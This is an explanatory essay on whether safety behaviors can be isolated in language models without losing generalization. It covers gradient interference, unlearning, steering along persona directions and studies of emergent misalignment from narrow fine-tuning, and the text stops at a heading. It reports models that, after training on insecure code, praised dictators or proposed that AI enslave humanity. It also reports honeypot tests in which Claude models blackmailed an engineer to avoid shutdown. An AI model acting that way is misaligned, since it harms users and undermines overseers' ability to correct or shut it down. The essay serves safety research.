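# Can safety behaviors be isolated in a model without losing the generalization that makes them work?

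## What does it mean to isolate a behavior, and why might isolation cost generalization?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and answer honestly. The same internal machinery does all of this, but AI safety researchers often want to work on one behavior separately. They might want to delete a model's knowledge of how to make pathogens while keeping the rest of its knowledge of biology, or prevent a customer's later training from weakening its refusals. Isolating a behavior means confining it to some part of the model, or to some set of circumstances, so that people can inspect, change or remove it without changing anything else.

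Safety training relies on different behaviors sharing parts of the model. Nobody can write down every harmful request in advance, so a model trained on thousands of examples has to behave well on requests that only loosely resemble them. Generalization is training's effect on how the model handles inputs that were not in the training data, and much of it seems to come from the sharing that isolation would remove. The same sharing lets bad behavior learned in one context spread to others, and it means that removing one behavior can damage related ones.

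### Parameters, activations and the tools for changing them

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations are the numbers the network computes, layer by layer, from those weights and a particular input. A representation is a pattern of activations that encodes something about the input or the model's own role, for instance that a request is in French or is dangerous.

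Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which is lower when the model's output is closer to the desired one. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Training repeatedly moves all the parameters a small distance against the gradient, which lowers the loss. Fine-tuning applies the same process to an already trained model, for less time and on a smaller, selected dataset.

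Many fine-tunes freeze the original weights and train only a LoRA adapter, a small, removable set of added weights. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. They trained three LoRA adapters for one small model, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations.

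The activations at one layer form a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of axes. A direction is a single axis in that space, and a subspace is a small set of axes. A common way to find a direction is to average the activations over one kind of text and subtract the average over another. Haseeb and Tahir did this with 50 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts. Researchers test what a direction does by adding it to the activations while the model writes (steering) or removing it (ablation). When Haseeb and Tahir steered their sports model along its direction, an automated judge marked 48 of 80 answers as misaligned, up from 30 of 80.

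Sparse autoencoders can find directions without a contrast chosen beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each pattern of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries, called features, often correspond to something a person can name. It is uncertain whether single directions are the right unit. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) represents the activation space as a collection of regions, each with its own center and small subspace of variation. This method often steered models more strongly than sparse autoencoders did.

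### Three targets and three senses

Dangerous knowledge, such as a procedure for culturing a pathogen, is the target with the clearest boundaries. Unlearning means trying to remove chosen knowledge (the forget set) from a trained model while keeping the rest (the retain set). The removal has to hold when questions about the removed knowledge are paraphrased, but it doesn't need to generalize much further.

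A rule of conduct, such as refusing harmful requests, differs from knowledge because the model may keep what it knows and only has to act in a certain way when a condition holds. The rule should extend to new wordings, other languages and disguised requests, but not to harmless questions that look similar, since refusing those is over-refusal. A general disposition such as honesty is not limited to a subject. Developers want it in medical advice, in code review and in a model's account of its own mistakes, and a model that was honest only in the situations covered by its training data would hardly be honest. We would expect isolation to reduce generalization least for knowledge and most for dispositions, because dispositions are supposed to apply most widely.

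People also mean different things by "isolated". A behavior can be isolated by place, if it depends on a small group of weights; by direction, if it depends on one axis or a small subspace of the activations; or by situation, if it appears only on some inputs. A behavior that is isolated in one sense may not be isolated in another.

A LoRA adapter completely isolates a behavior by location, because its weights are separate and removing them restores the original model exactly. But in Haseeb and Tahir's three adapted models, this separation did not confine the behavior to its training subject. The models gave misaligned answers between 27% and 35% of the time on 168 prompts outside the training subjects.

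Finding which activations matter for a behavior also may not show which weights to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied 652 facts in the model GPT-J using causal tracing, which scrambles the subject's name in a prompt, restores the original activations at a few layers, and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers. If the recovery showed where a fact is stored, editing the weights at that layer should have worked best, but it did not. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Some layers were good places to edit regardless of the tracing result. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that well-separated activations predict how well steering will work, but the evidence is correlational,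 and the model itself may not use the separation.

A model can also stop giving an answer while the weights that store it stay largely unchanged. Testing for this requires knowing which weights store the knowledge, and nobody knows that for an ordinary model. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by controlling where the knowledge was stored. They trained models on the personal details of invented people and let each group of profiles update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Then they applied standard unlearning methods and checked which weights had changed.

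SimNPO, the best of these methods, made the smaller model forget email addresses almost as well as a comparison method that had access to their true location in the weights. But SimNPO barely beat chance at changing the right weights, scoring 0.515 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the comparison method scored 0.915. Further training on other people's details brought back some of the deleted addresses, and more came back after SimNPO than after the comparison method. The comparison method had no such advantage for numerical details such as phone numbers, so changing the right weights seems to be only part of what protects against relearning.

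Two more terms help distinguish these findings. Localization is the degree to which a behavior or piece of knowledge depends on a small, identifiable part of the model. Entanglement is the degree to which two behaviors or bodies of knowledge share structure. A fact stored in very few weights that a hundred other facts also use would be both localized and entangled. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the model while holding the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed, and found that less entangled models gave a better balance between forgetting and retaining under all three algorithms.

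### The trade-off to first order

An early statement of the problem in neural networks dates from 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add. They first trained it on 17 sums that involved a one, such as 3 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on 17 sums that involved a two, and after a single round it could no longer answer the old ones. McCloskey and Cohen named this catastrophic interference. It occurred when the network was trained on the two sets one after the other, but not when it was trained on them together. A lookup table would have kept the old sums, because it stores each one in its own cell, but it could not have answered a sum that nobody had entered.

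A short calculation shows why the two properties go together. Let g_A be the gradient of the loss on task A, and g_B the gradient of the loss on task B. One training step on A moves the parameters θ by −η g_A, where η is a small number, the step size. To first order, the loss on B then becomes

L_B(θ − η g_A) ≈ L_B(θ) − η (g_A · g_B).

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, training on A also improves B, which *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) calls transfer. If it is negative, training on A makes B worse, which the paper calls interference. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) points out that the same quantity describes generalization when A is the training data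 and B is the test data.

Take an imaginary model with three parameters. Task A is refusing to explain how to make a poison, task B is refusing to explain how to make a bomb, and task C is answering a harmless question about pest control. All three tasks use the first parameter. Only A uses the second, and only B and C use the third. Let the gradients be

g_A = (2, 1, 0), g_B = (2, 0, 1), g_C = (−2, 0, 1),

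and let η be 0.1. Since g_A · g_B = 4, a step on A lowers the loss on B by about 0.4, although no bomb request was in the training data. Since g_A · g_C = −4, the same step raises the loss on C by about 0.4, and the model drifts toward over-refusal. A's own loss falls by η(g_A · g_A), or about 0.5.

Now suppose the trainer blocks A's update to the shared parameter, so that only the second parameter moves. Training on A then no longer harms C, but it no longer helps B either. A's own progress drops from 0.5 to 0.1, because most of it came through the shared parameter. More steps could make up the lost progress on A, but they would never improve B, which does not depend on the second parameter. *Gradient Routing*, by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), introduced a method for blocking updates in this way in real networks.

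A middle course is to remove only the part of a gradient that conflicts with another objective. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that does this when the gradient of a user's task has a negative dot product with the gradient of a safety objective. Using the same method here to protect C from A changes g_A to (0.4, 1, 0.8), whose dot product with g_C is zero.

| Approximate change in loss | Ordinary step on A | Shared parameter blocked | Conflict with C subtracted |
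|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.18 |
| Task B | −0.4 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Task C | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the transfer to B survives, but the trainer needs C's gradient, so the method protects only the tasks that someone thought to include. Such conflicts are common in practice. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports a negative product between the gradients of the user's task and the safety objective in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps.

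Riemer and colleagues note that if two tasks share no weights, the product is always zero and there is neither interference nor transfer, while if they share all their weights, the potential for both is greatest. The sign of the product determines which occurs, so a designer who wants B's benefit without C's harm needs the model to represent bombs and pest control differently. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyze exactly. It finds that when learning transfers between tasks, the network ignores the differences between them.

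The product can also be measured in real models. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that had learned to write insecure code and had then begun to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. It compared the gradients of those harmful answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure pieces of code. The gradient of a randomly chosen insecure example was more similar to those of the harmful answers than the gradient of a randomly chosen secure one 60.4% of the time in the first model and 86.5% in the second, where chance would give 50%. The sign matches the formula's prediction, but the strength varies a good deal, and the gradients come from models that already behaved harmfully. The results are consistent with the account but do not prove that overlap caused the spread.

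A practical test by Reddy and colleagues adds some support. They took a public fine-tuning dataset and removed the 20% of examples whose gradients aligned best with unsafe answers. When models were trained on the remainder, the success rate of an automated attack against them fell by up to 22%.

Evidence from unlearning also points to shared weights. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) found that models normally recall well-connected facts more often than isolated ones. After an unlearning method that raises the loss on the forget set, the models recalled the best-connected facts least often. They attribute this to catastrophic interference, in which each update to remove one fact also changes parameters used for connected facts. However, they measured connection by how often names occur together in texts, so the shared parameters are an inference.

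### What the approximation leaves out

The formula holds for small steps. Over larger steps, the curvature of the loss (the rate at which the gradient changes) also matters. In the example, a step on A moves the shared parameter by 0.2. If B's loss had a curvature of 20 along that parameter, the second-order term would add ½ × 20 × 0.2² = 0.4 to B's loss and cancel the whole benefit.

This omission is serious for safety behaviors that a model has already learned well. The gradient of such a behavior's loss is close to zero, so the first-order term is small whatever the later training contains, and curvature can account for much of the damage. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) separates the two contributions for a model trained on one domain after another, and shows that a small overlap between gradients does not by itself determine the size of the curvature term. A gradient product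 near zero is therefore weak evidence that training one behavior will not damage the other.

Training also takes many steps, and the model's representations can change along the way. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, illustrate how the effects of these steps accumulate in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Each training step on a 4 slightly raises the network's confidence that a similar-looking 9 is a 4, and over many steps the two classes become linked in its predictions. Their analysis defines the similarity between examples by the model's current state, and this similarity usually changes slowly when the steps are small. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) gives the stricter condition: the similarity stays nearly fixed in sufficiently wide, properly initialized networks with small learning rates,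 but otherwise it can change as the network adapts. The first-order picture should therefore describe a brief fine-tune better than it describes training from scratch, when the model is still forming the representations that determine which tasks overlap.

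## Why does narrow training change behavior far outside its subject?

The first-order formula ties spread to overlapping gradients, but it does not explain why gradients overlap for tasks with no subject in common, such as writing Python code and advising someone who needs money. Most research on this question concerns emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. At that point it was still unclear how the behavior spreads between tasks, according to Nature Asia, the publisher's regional site. Several competing explanations have different consequences for isolation. If the spread is a side effect of how training happens to proceed, better training might avoid it, but if the model learns the narrow behavior by learning a broad one, there may be no separate narrow behavior to isolate.

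### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a hidden security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, Nature Asia reports, while the original model rarely did. The researchers then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers recommended crimes, praised dictators or proposed that AI should enslave humanity.

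A second model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites a misalignment rate of about 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the researchers had preregistered. The original model's rate on the selected questions was 0%. The 6% figure is probably the better guide to how far the behavior spread, since nobody chose those questions for their results.

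The most informative part of the experiment was a control in which Betley and colleagues kept the vulnerable code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, although models that behave well on general questions can still misbehave when a prompt contains cues from their training data. The code was the same in both datasets, so the code alone cannot explain why the misalignment spread. Its meaning in context differed, because the assistant in the original dataset gave the user something harmful without saying so, while the assistant in the control did what the user asked.

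The effect also occurs in subjects other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects produced broad misalignment, and training on correct answers did not. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones, such as telling people never to see a doctor.

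Broad misalignment does not seem to come simply from fine-tuning wearing away the model's safety training, because a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a reasoning model received only a score that was higher for inaccurate answers. A score contains much less information than a written answer, so they suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

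### Characters that cut across subjects

Wang and colleagues propose that this representation is a persona, or character. In pre-training, its initial training on a large amount of text, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, some of them malicious. If the model is then fine-tuned on bad advice about cars, strengthening a malicious persona makes that advice more probable, which lowers the loss, so training strengthens that persona. The persona also influences answers about money and politics, so those answers change too. In the three-parameter example, the persona would correspond to the parameter that all the tasks share.

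Wang and colleagues looked for such characters by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most. They then steered the model with each of these features, and ten had strong effects. The strongest responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. A persona feature is an internal direction of this kind, which represents a type of character and affects behavior across many subjects.

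The toxic persona feature was also an early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared once bad examples made up 25% of a health dataset or 75% of a code dataset. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm, and different features produced different misbehavior. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors.

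Fine-tuning on bad advice weakens some features as well. In OpenAI's follow-up post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Tom Dupré la Tour examined the features whose activity had fallen most. The one that fell furthest is normally most active where the assistant's reply begins. Restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model, without making the answers incoherent. Suppressing many of the features that best restored good behavior caused little misalignment in the original model. This evidence suggests that emergent misalignment involves both strengthening a bad character and weakening the usual assistant character.

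*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to four open-weight models from three families. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice gave misalignment rates between 17% and 35%. Steering a previously well-aligned Gemma 3 27B with a single feature, one that responds to attempts to talk an assistant into an "evil" mode, raised the rate to 62%. About a fifth of the candidate features caused misalignment when steered, while randomly chosen features from the same pool of changed features almost never did. How much a feature had changed during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it would steer the model.

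Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the causal features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. The documents came from an open collection that stands in for the models' undisclosed training data, so the results indicate what kind of text the features respond to but only suggest where the features came from. Fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did.

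That difference could come from the question-and-answer form or the machine-written phrasing. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the form. Training on the most downvoted human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum caused broad misalignment. Training on the most upvoted answers also caused some, which is hard to explain with the persona account because good chemistry answers are poor evidence of a malicious character.

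### A subspace found before the fine-tuning

Wang and Vetter and their colleagues found their features by comparing misaligned models with aligned ones. A feature found this way might be a symptom of misalignment, even if adjusting it also changes how misaligned the model is. In July 2026, Nadaf instead extracted a candidate subspace from a model before any harmful fine-tuning, then tested its effects.

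Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters, write a response and then ran that response through the model twice. The instructions before the response described the speaker as dangerously reckless in one pass and carefully cautious in the other. Because only the instructions changed, any difference in the activations came from how they described the speaker. For each of four subjects (medicine, finance, extreme sports and code), Nadaf kept the four directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space that captured most of this difference.

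The four subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical, while random subspaces of that size would overlap by less than 0.001. A similar procedure with formal and casual writing gave a subspace that overlapped with the persona subspace by only 0.18, so writing style does not account for most of it.

Nadaf then removed the shared subspace from the activations, or added it to them, at different stages. The misalignment rates below all use the same scoring method, but the experiment on weight updates trained fewer parts of the model and had its own baseline.

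| Intervention | Broad misalignment | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% → 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace |
| Remove it from activations after fine-tuning, while the model answers | about 36% of the misalignment disappears | no reduction with a random subspace |
| Block weight updates along it during fine-tuning | 26.7% → 26.6% | |
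| Add it to the original model, with no fine-tuning | 0.0% → 45.4% | no misalignment with a random vector |

These results are strong evidence that the subspace matters. Blocking it in the activations prevented misalignment, but blocking the same directions in the weight updates did nothing, so different senses of isolation can give very different results. Removing the subspace after training had only a partial effect, either because the model has other ways to produce the behavior by then or because the later intervention is weaker.

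Editing the weights afterwards did not help. After one such edit, Nadaf extracted the persona directions again and found about 97% of them back inside the subspace the edit was supposed to have cleared.

The intervention that prevented misalignment also eliminated the narrow behavior the model had been trained to show, which was giving bad advice in the training subject. Nadaf had required in advance that the model keep this behavior to within five points, but the score for it fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The bad advice stands in for any narrow lesson a developer might want to teach without side effects, and the method did not separate the lesson from its side effects.

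Part of the fall in the narrow score comes from how it was measured. The same alignment ratings determined both scores, so anything that improved all answers would lower the narrow score too. Nadaf also offers a more substantial explanation, that being a reckless adviser in one subject may already be part of the general character. Nadaf did not test whether the altered model could still portray a bad character, so the projection may have removed that capacity entirely.

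All these results come from one model. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) ran the same removal on models of two other sizes and that misalignment fell in both. But when they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction during training, instead of removing the direction, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the constant steering. Nadaf also started from a model that had already been through instruction training, so it is unclear whether the subspace comes from that training or from pre-training.

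### Inference about the author, or accumulated side effects

Nadaf uses these experiments to decide between two explanations of the spread. According to the inference account, training data serves as evidence about who wrote it. Someone who competently writes insecure code for an unsuspecting user is probably untrustworthy in other matters, so training on that code changes the model's general representation of the author, which it uses for every subject. The educational framing blocks this inference by giving an innocent reason for the same code.

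The accumulation account explains the broad change without assuming an author. In this account, the narrow task shares parameters with unrelated behavior, so changes to that behavior build up over many training steps.

The two accounts make different predictions. If the model infers an author, the link between bad code and bad behavior elsewhere should exist before fine-tuning, and removing the model's representation of the author should stop the spread. Bad data from four subjects should also affect behavior more broadly than the same amount from one subject, because it is better evidence that the author has a bad character. If side effects accumulate instead, bad behavior should still be able to spread in other ways after one small subspace is removed, and dividing the same amount of data among more subjects should not strengthen the effect.

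Nadaf found a small effect for the first prediction. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, the first training step on insecure code raised the model's preference for misaligned answers more than the first step on the educational version did. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two steps shared, and a step on harmless chat raised that preference more than insecure code did. Most of the early shift therefore has nothing to do with bad intent, and the inference account doesn't explain it.

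The original control result did not reproduce in this model's answers either. After Nadaf's own fine-tuning, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

The test with several subjects also gave a modest result. Nadaf divided a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects and measured the rise in the log-probability of misaligned answers. It rose by 128 units, compared with 115 for a harmless mixture of the same size and 116 when Nadaf trained on the four subjects separately and added the resulting weight changes. The excess was reliable but well below the threshold Nadaf had set in advance. On a second measure, which also accounts for the probability of good answers, the added weight changes had the larger effect. The judge model rated 27% of the four-subject model's generated answers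 as misaligned, against an average of 15% for one subject, but this difference could be due to chance.

Nadaf concludes that the inference account fits better, but that accumulation causes a broad underlying drift. This argument relies mostly on the removal experiment, which is less decisive than it looks. If the narrow task itself depends on the persona subspace, removing the subspace would stop the narrow learning, leaving no side effects to accumulate. The narrow behavior did disappear, as we would expect in that case.

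Training on false but harmless statements can also cause misalignment. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on incorrect answers to math problems. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more absurd. In a second experiment, they taught the model single false facts using two kinds of dataset. The first contained instructions to assert the false fact and never acknowledge that it was false, and the second described a coherent world in which the fact was true. The second kind caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. With the first kind, misalignment was higher for facts where the model still believed the truth more strongly, as measured by a probe on its activations (correlation 0.96).

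Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to the inconsistency between what a model asserts and what it represents as true. The result is also consistent with the inference account, because someone who states what they know to be false is lying, while someone describing a different world is not. But the persona directions they tested, including ones for dishonesty and evil, were about equally active on both datasets and did not predict which would cause more misalignment. If the misalignment does come from inferring an author, those directions do not capture the inference.

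### How the spread follows the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. A model that had simply switched to an evil character should instead be about equally harmful across open questions. The researchers used 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and measured how far each prompt's activations in the original model lay from the average of the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between this distance and harmfulness after fine-tuning was −0.73. The original models' own harmfulness showed almost no such pattern. Li and colleagues calculated the correlation on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance would predict the harmfulness of a single answer less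 well.

Li and colleagues then told the original models, without any fine-tuning, to behave in an evil way. On average, distance from the training data no longer mattered, and they conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general change of persona. But results varied considerably between models. In Olmo-3.1-32B, one of the four models in this comparison, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning.

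The form of the data mattered as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks and insecure code as advice, leaving the substance unchanged. Misalignment was 52.5% lower on average with the code versions. This bears on claims that different harmful datasets all push a model in one common direction. The directions from medical and financial advice were very similar in Olmo (0.77, where 1 is identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

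Haseeb and Tahir found that three of the five most important locations for attention heads, which move information between words, recurred in all their misaligned models. All of those models had trained on advice, and Li and colleagues also found agreement for that kind of data. Nadaf's shared subspace did include code, but Nadaf found it by describing the speaker to a model without narrow training. A model may represent reckless speakers similarly in every subject and still change in different directions when trained on different kinds of data.

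Fine-tuning may also damage how a model represents characters in general. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked models to answer a questionnaire on moral values while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. Insecure-code training also made the same character's repeated answers less stable, although much of that instability also appeared after harmless training. In one large Qwen model, the activations for 1,000 characters varied along fewer dimensions after insecure-code training. Costa and Vicente believe a model can shift toward a darker character and lose distinctions between characters at the same time.

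### The search for a narrower solution

If a model could learn the narrow behavior alone from the training data, a different course of training might find that solution. To test this, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using several schedules for changing the step size during training. A schedule that repeatedly raises and lowers the step size can move a model from one solution to another. The researchers looked for any run with a lower training loss than another run and better behavior on unrelated questions. The apparent differences shrank as they tested on more questions, and they found no meaningfully narrower solution.

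The search shows that ordinary training doesn't readily reach a narrow solution. In most runs outside the search, too, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. But the search covered one dataset and varied only the schedule, so all its runs may have reached the same solution, and it doesn't show that narrow solutions are impossible.

Stopping early may avoid part of the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein found in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that models learn the intended task before they become broadly misaligned. In most cases, stopping at the right point avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance. This is compatible with the failed search, because the loss can keep falling after a model has mostly mastered a task. A developer who stops early gives up the last improvements in loss, but much of the broad change seems to happen during that last stretch of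 training.

Further training can also partly separate the broad behavior from the narrow one. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o that had learned from insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, which left almost no misalignment. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%, but the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

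### Doubts about the measurements

Such quick recoveries may depend on accidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to reverse the resulting misalignment, and the model then resisted becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

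Nadaf replies that the mismatch was in answers that Rao and colleagues had generated, and that correcting it removed the apparent immunity but not the misalignment. Nadaf seems right about the initial effect, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. Rao and colleagues' result is still a reason to check answer lengths before accepting that a few hundred good examples can repair a model.

Reported rates of emergent misalignment also differ widely between models. Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, whereas Vetter and colleagues produced it in all four of theirs, which had 7 to 27 billion. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that vague concepts, fragile datasets and too few causal tests have led researchers to overinterpret such results. They also showed that the rate changes substantially when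 the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark that addresses several of these complaints. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and scored eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They excluded test questions about the training subject and measured each model's general abilities before and after fine-tuning. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers, and these comparison models showed almost no increase in misalignment. Misalignment therefore does spread beyond the training subject in the models tested, and the spread depends on the bad answers rather than on fine-tuning itself.

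On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result, the average shift toward misalignment ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to the number of parameters. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Qwen3.8's near-zero result may be because the LoRA adapters left an important component untouched in 48 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and their error estimates leave out the variation between training runs.

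Models with the same overall rate of misbehavior often misbehaved in different ways. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley's eight questions, the largest difference on any one behavior was typically 0.28, four times what repeated sampling of the test questions would produce. Averaged over the eight models, training on the insecure-code dataset produced a rate of zero on Betley's questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. A developer who relied on those original questions would have concluded that the training had not changed behavior outside coding.

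## Does good behavior spread in the same way?

Confining a safety behavior to the cases in its training data would give up much of what safety training achieves if good behavior spreads as widely as bad behavior does. Little would be lost if good behavior barely spreads, but developers would then have to train for each dangerous situation separately. In a Harvard course project described in the post *some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, models trained on well-aligned answers about bioethics also gave better answers about environmental policy, a preliminary sign that good behavior does spread. Anthropic and OpenAI have since tested this on a larger scale.

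### Look-alike cases and reasons

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes took extreme actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's behavior mainly to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats without tools, but in the tests the model acted on its own, for example by reading and sending emails. The model also behaved worse when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude, so the character Anthropic had trained seems to have carried over only partly to the new situation.

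The researchers tried several kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured the results with three honeypots, tests that offer a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. There was one each for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

They first trained on scenarios very similar to the tests, using only transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new answers to such scenarios with extra instructions in the prompt, telling the assistant, for instance, to weigh ethical rules and be open about uncertainty. They deleted these instructions before training. In the new answers, the assistant made the same decision but more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on these answers worked much better.

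In a third dataset, the AI faced no temptation itself but gave careful advice to a user who described a dilemma, such as whether to get around a safety rule for a good purpose.

| Additional training data | Size in tokens (pieces of words) | Average misalignment on the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Look-alike scenarios, assistant resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Look-alike scenarios, assistant resists and gives reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
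| The same, larger dataset | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest look-alike dataset, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. This result also depended on the last step of preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training, so the distant subject was not enough by itself.

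Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than only demonstrating the action. Their results fit this, but the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways, and no experiment removed the reasons while keeping everything else fixed. The first-order formula suggests that gradient size may also have contributed. The model wrote the plain look-alike answers itself, and it already avoided the bad action most of the time, so its loss on them was probably low and the gradients small. Answers with unfamiliar reasoning would have produced larger gradients.

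Training on the look-alike data lowered misalignment on the honeypots but not on a separate automated assessment of the model's alignment, where the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on look-alike scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence. Both the experiments and the comparison of released models suggest that look-alike training can isolate good behavior to situations that resemble the training data, even when no one intends it. A developer who relied on the honeypots alone would then overestimate how much the model had improved.

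### Documents and stories

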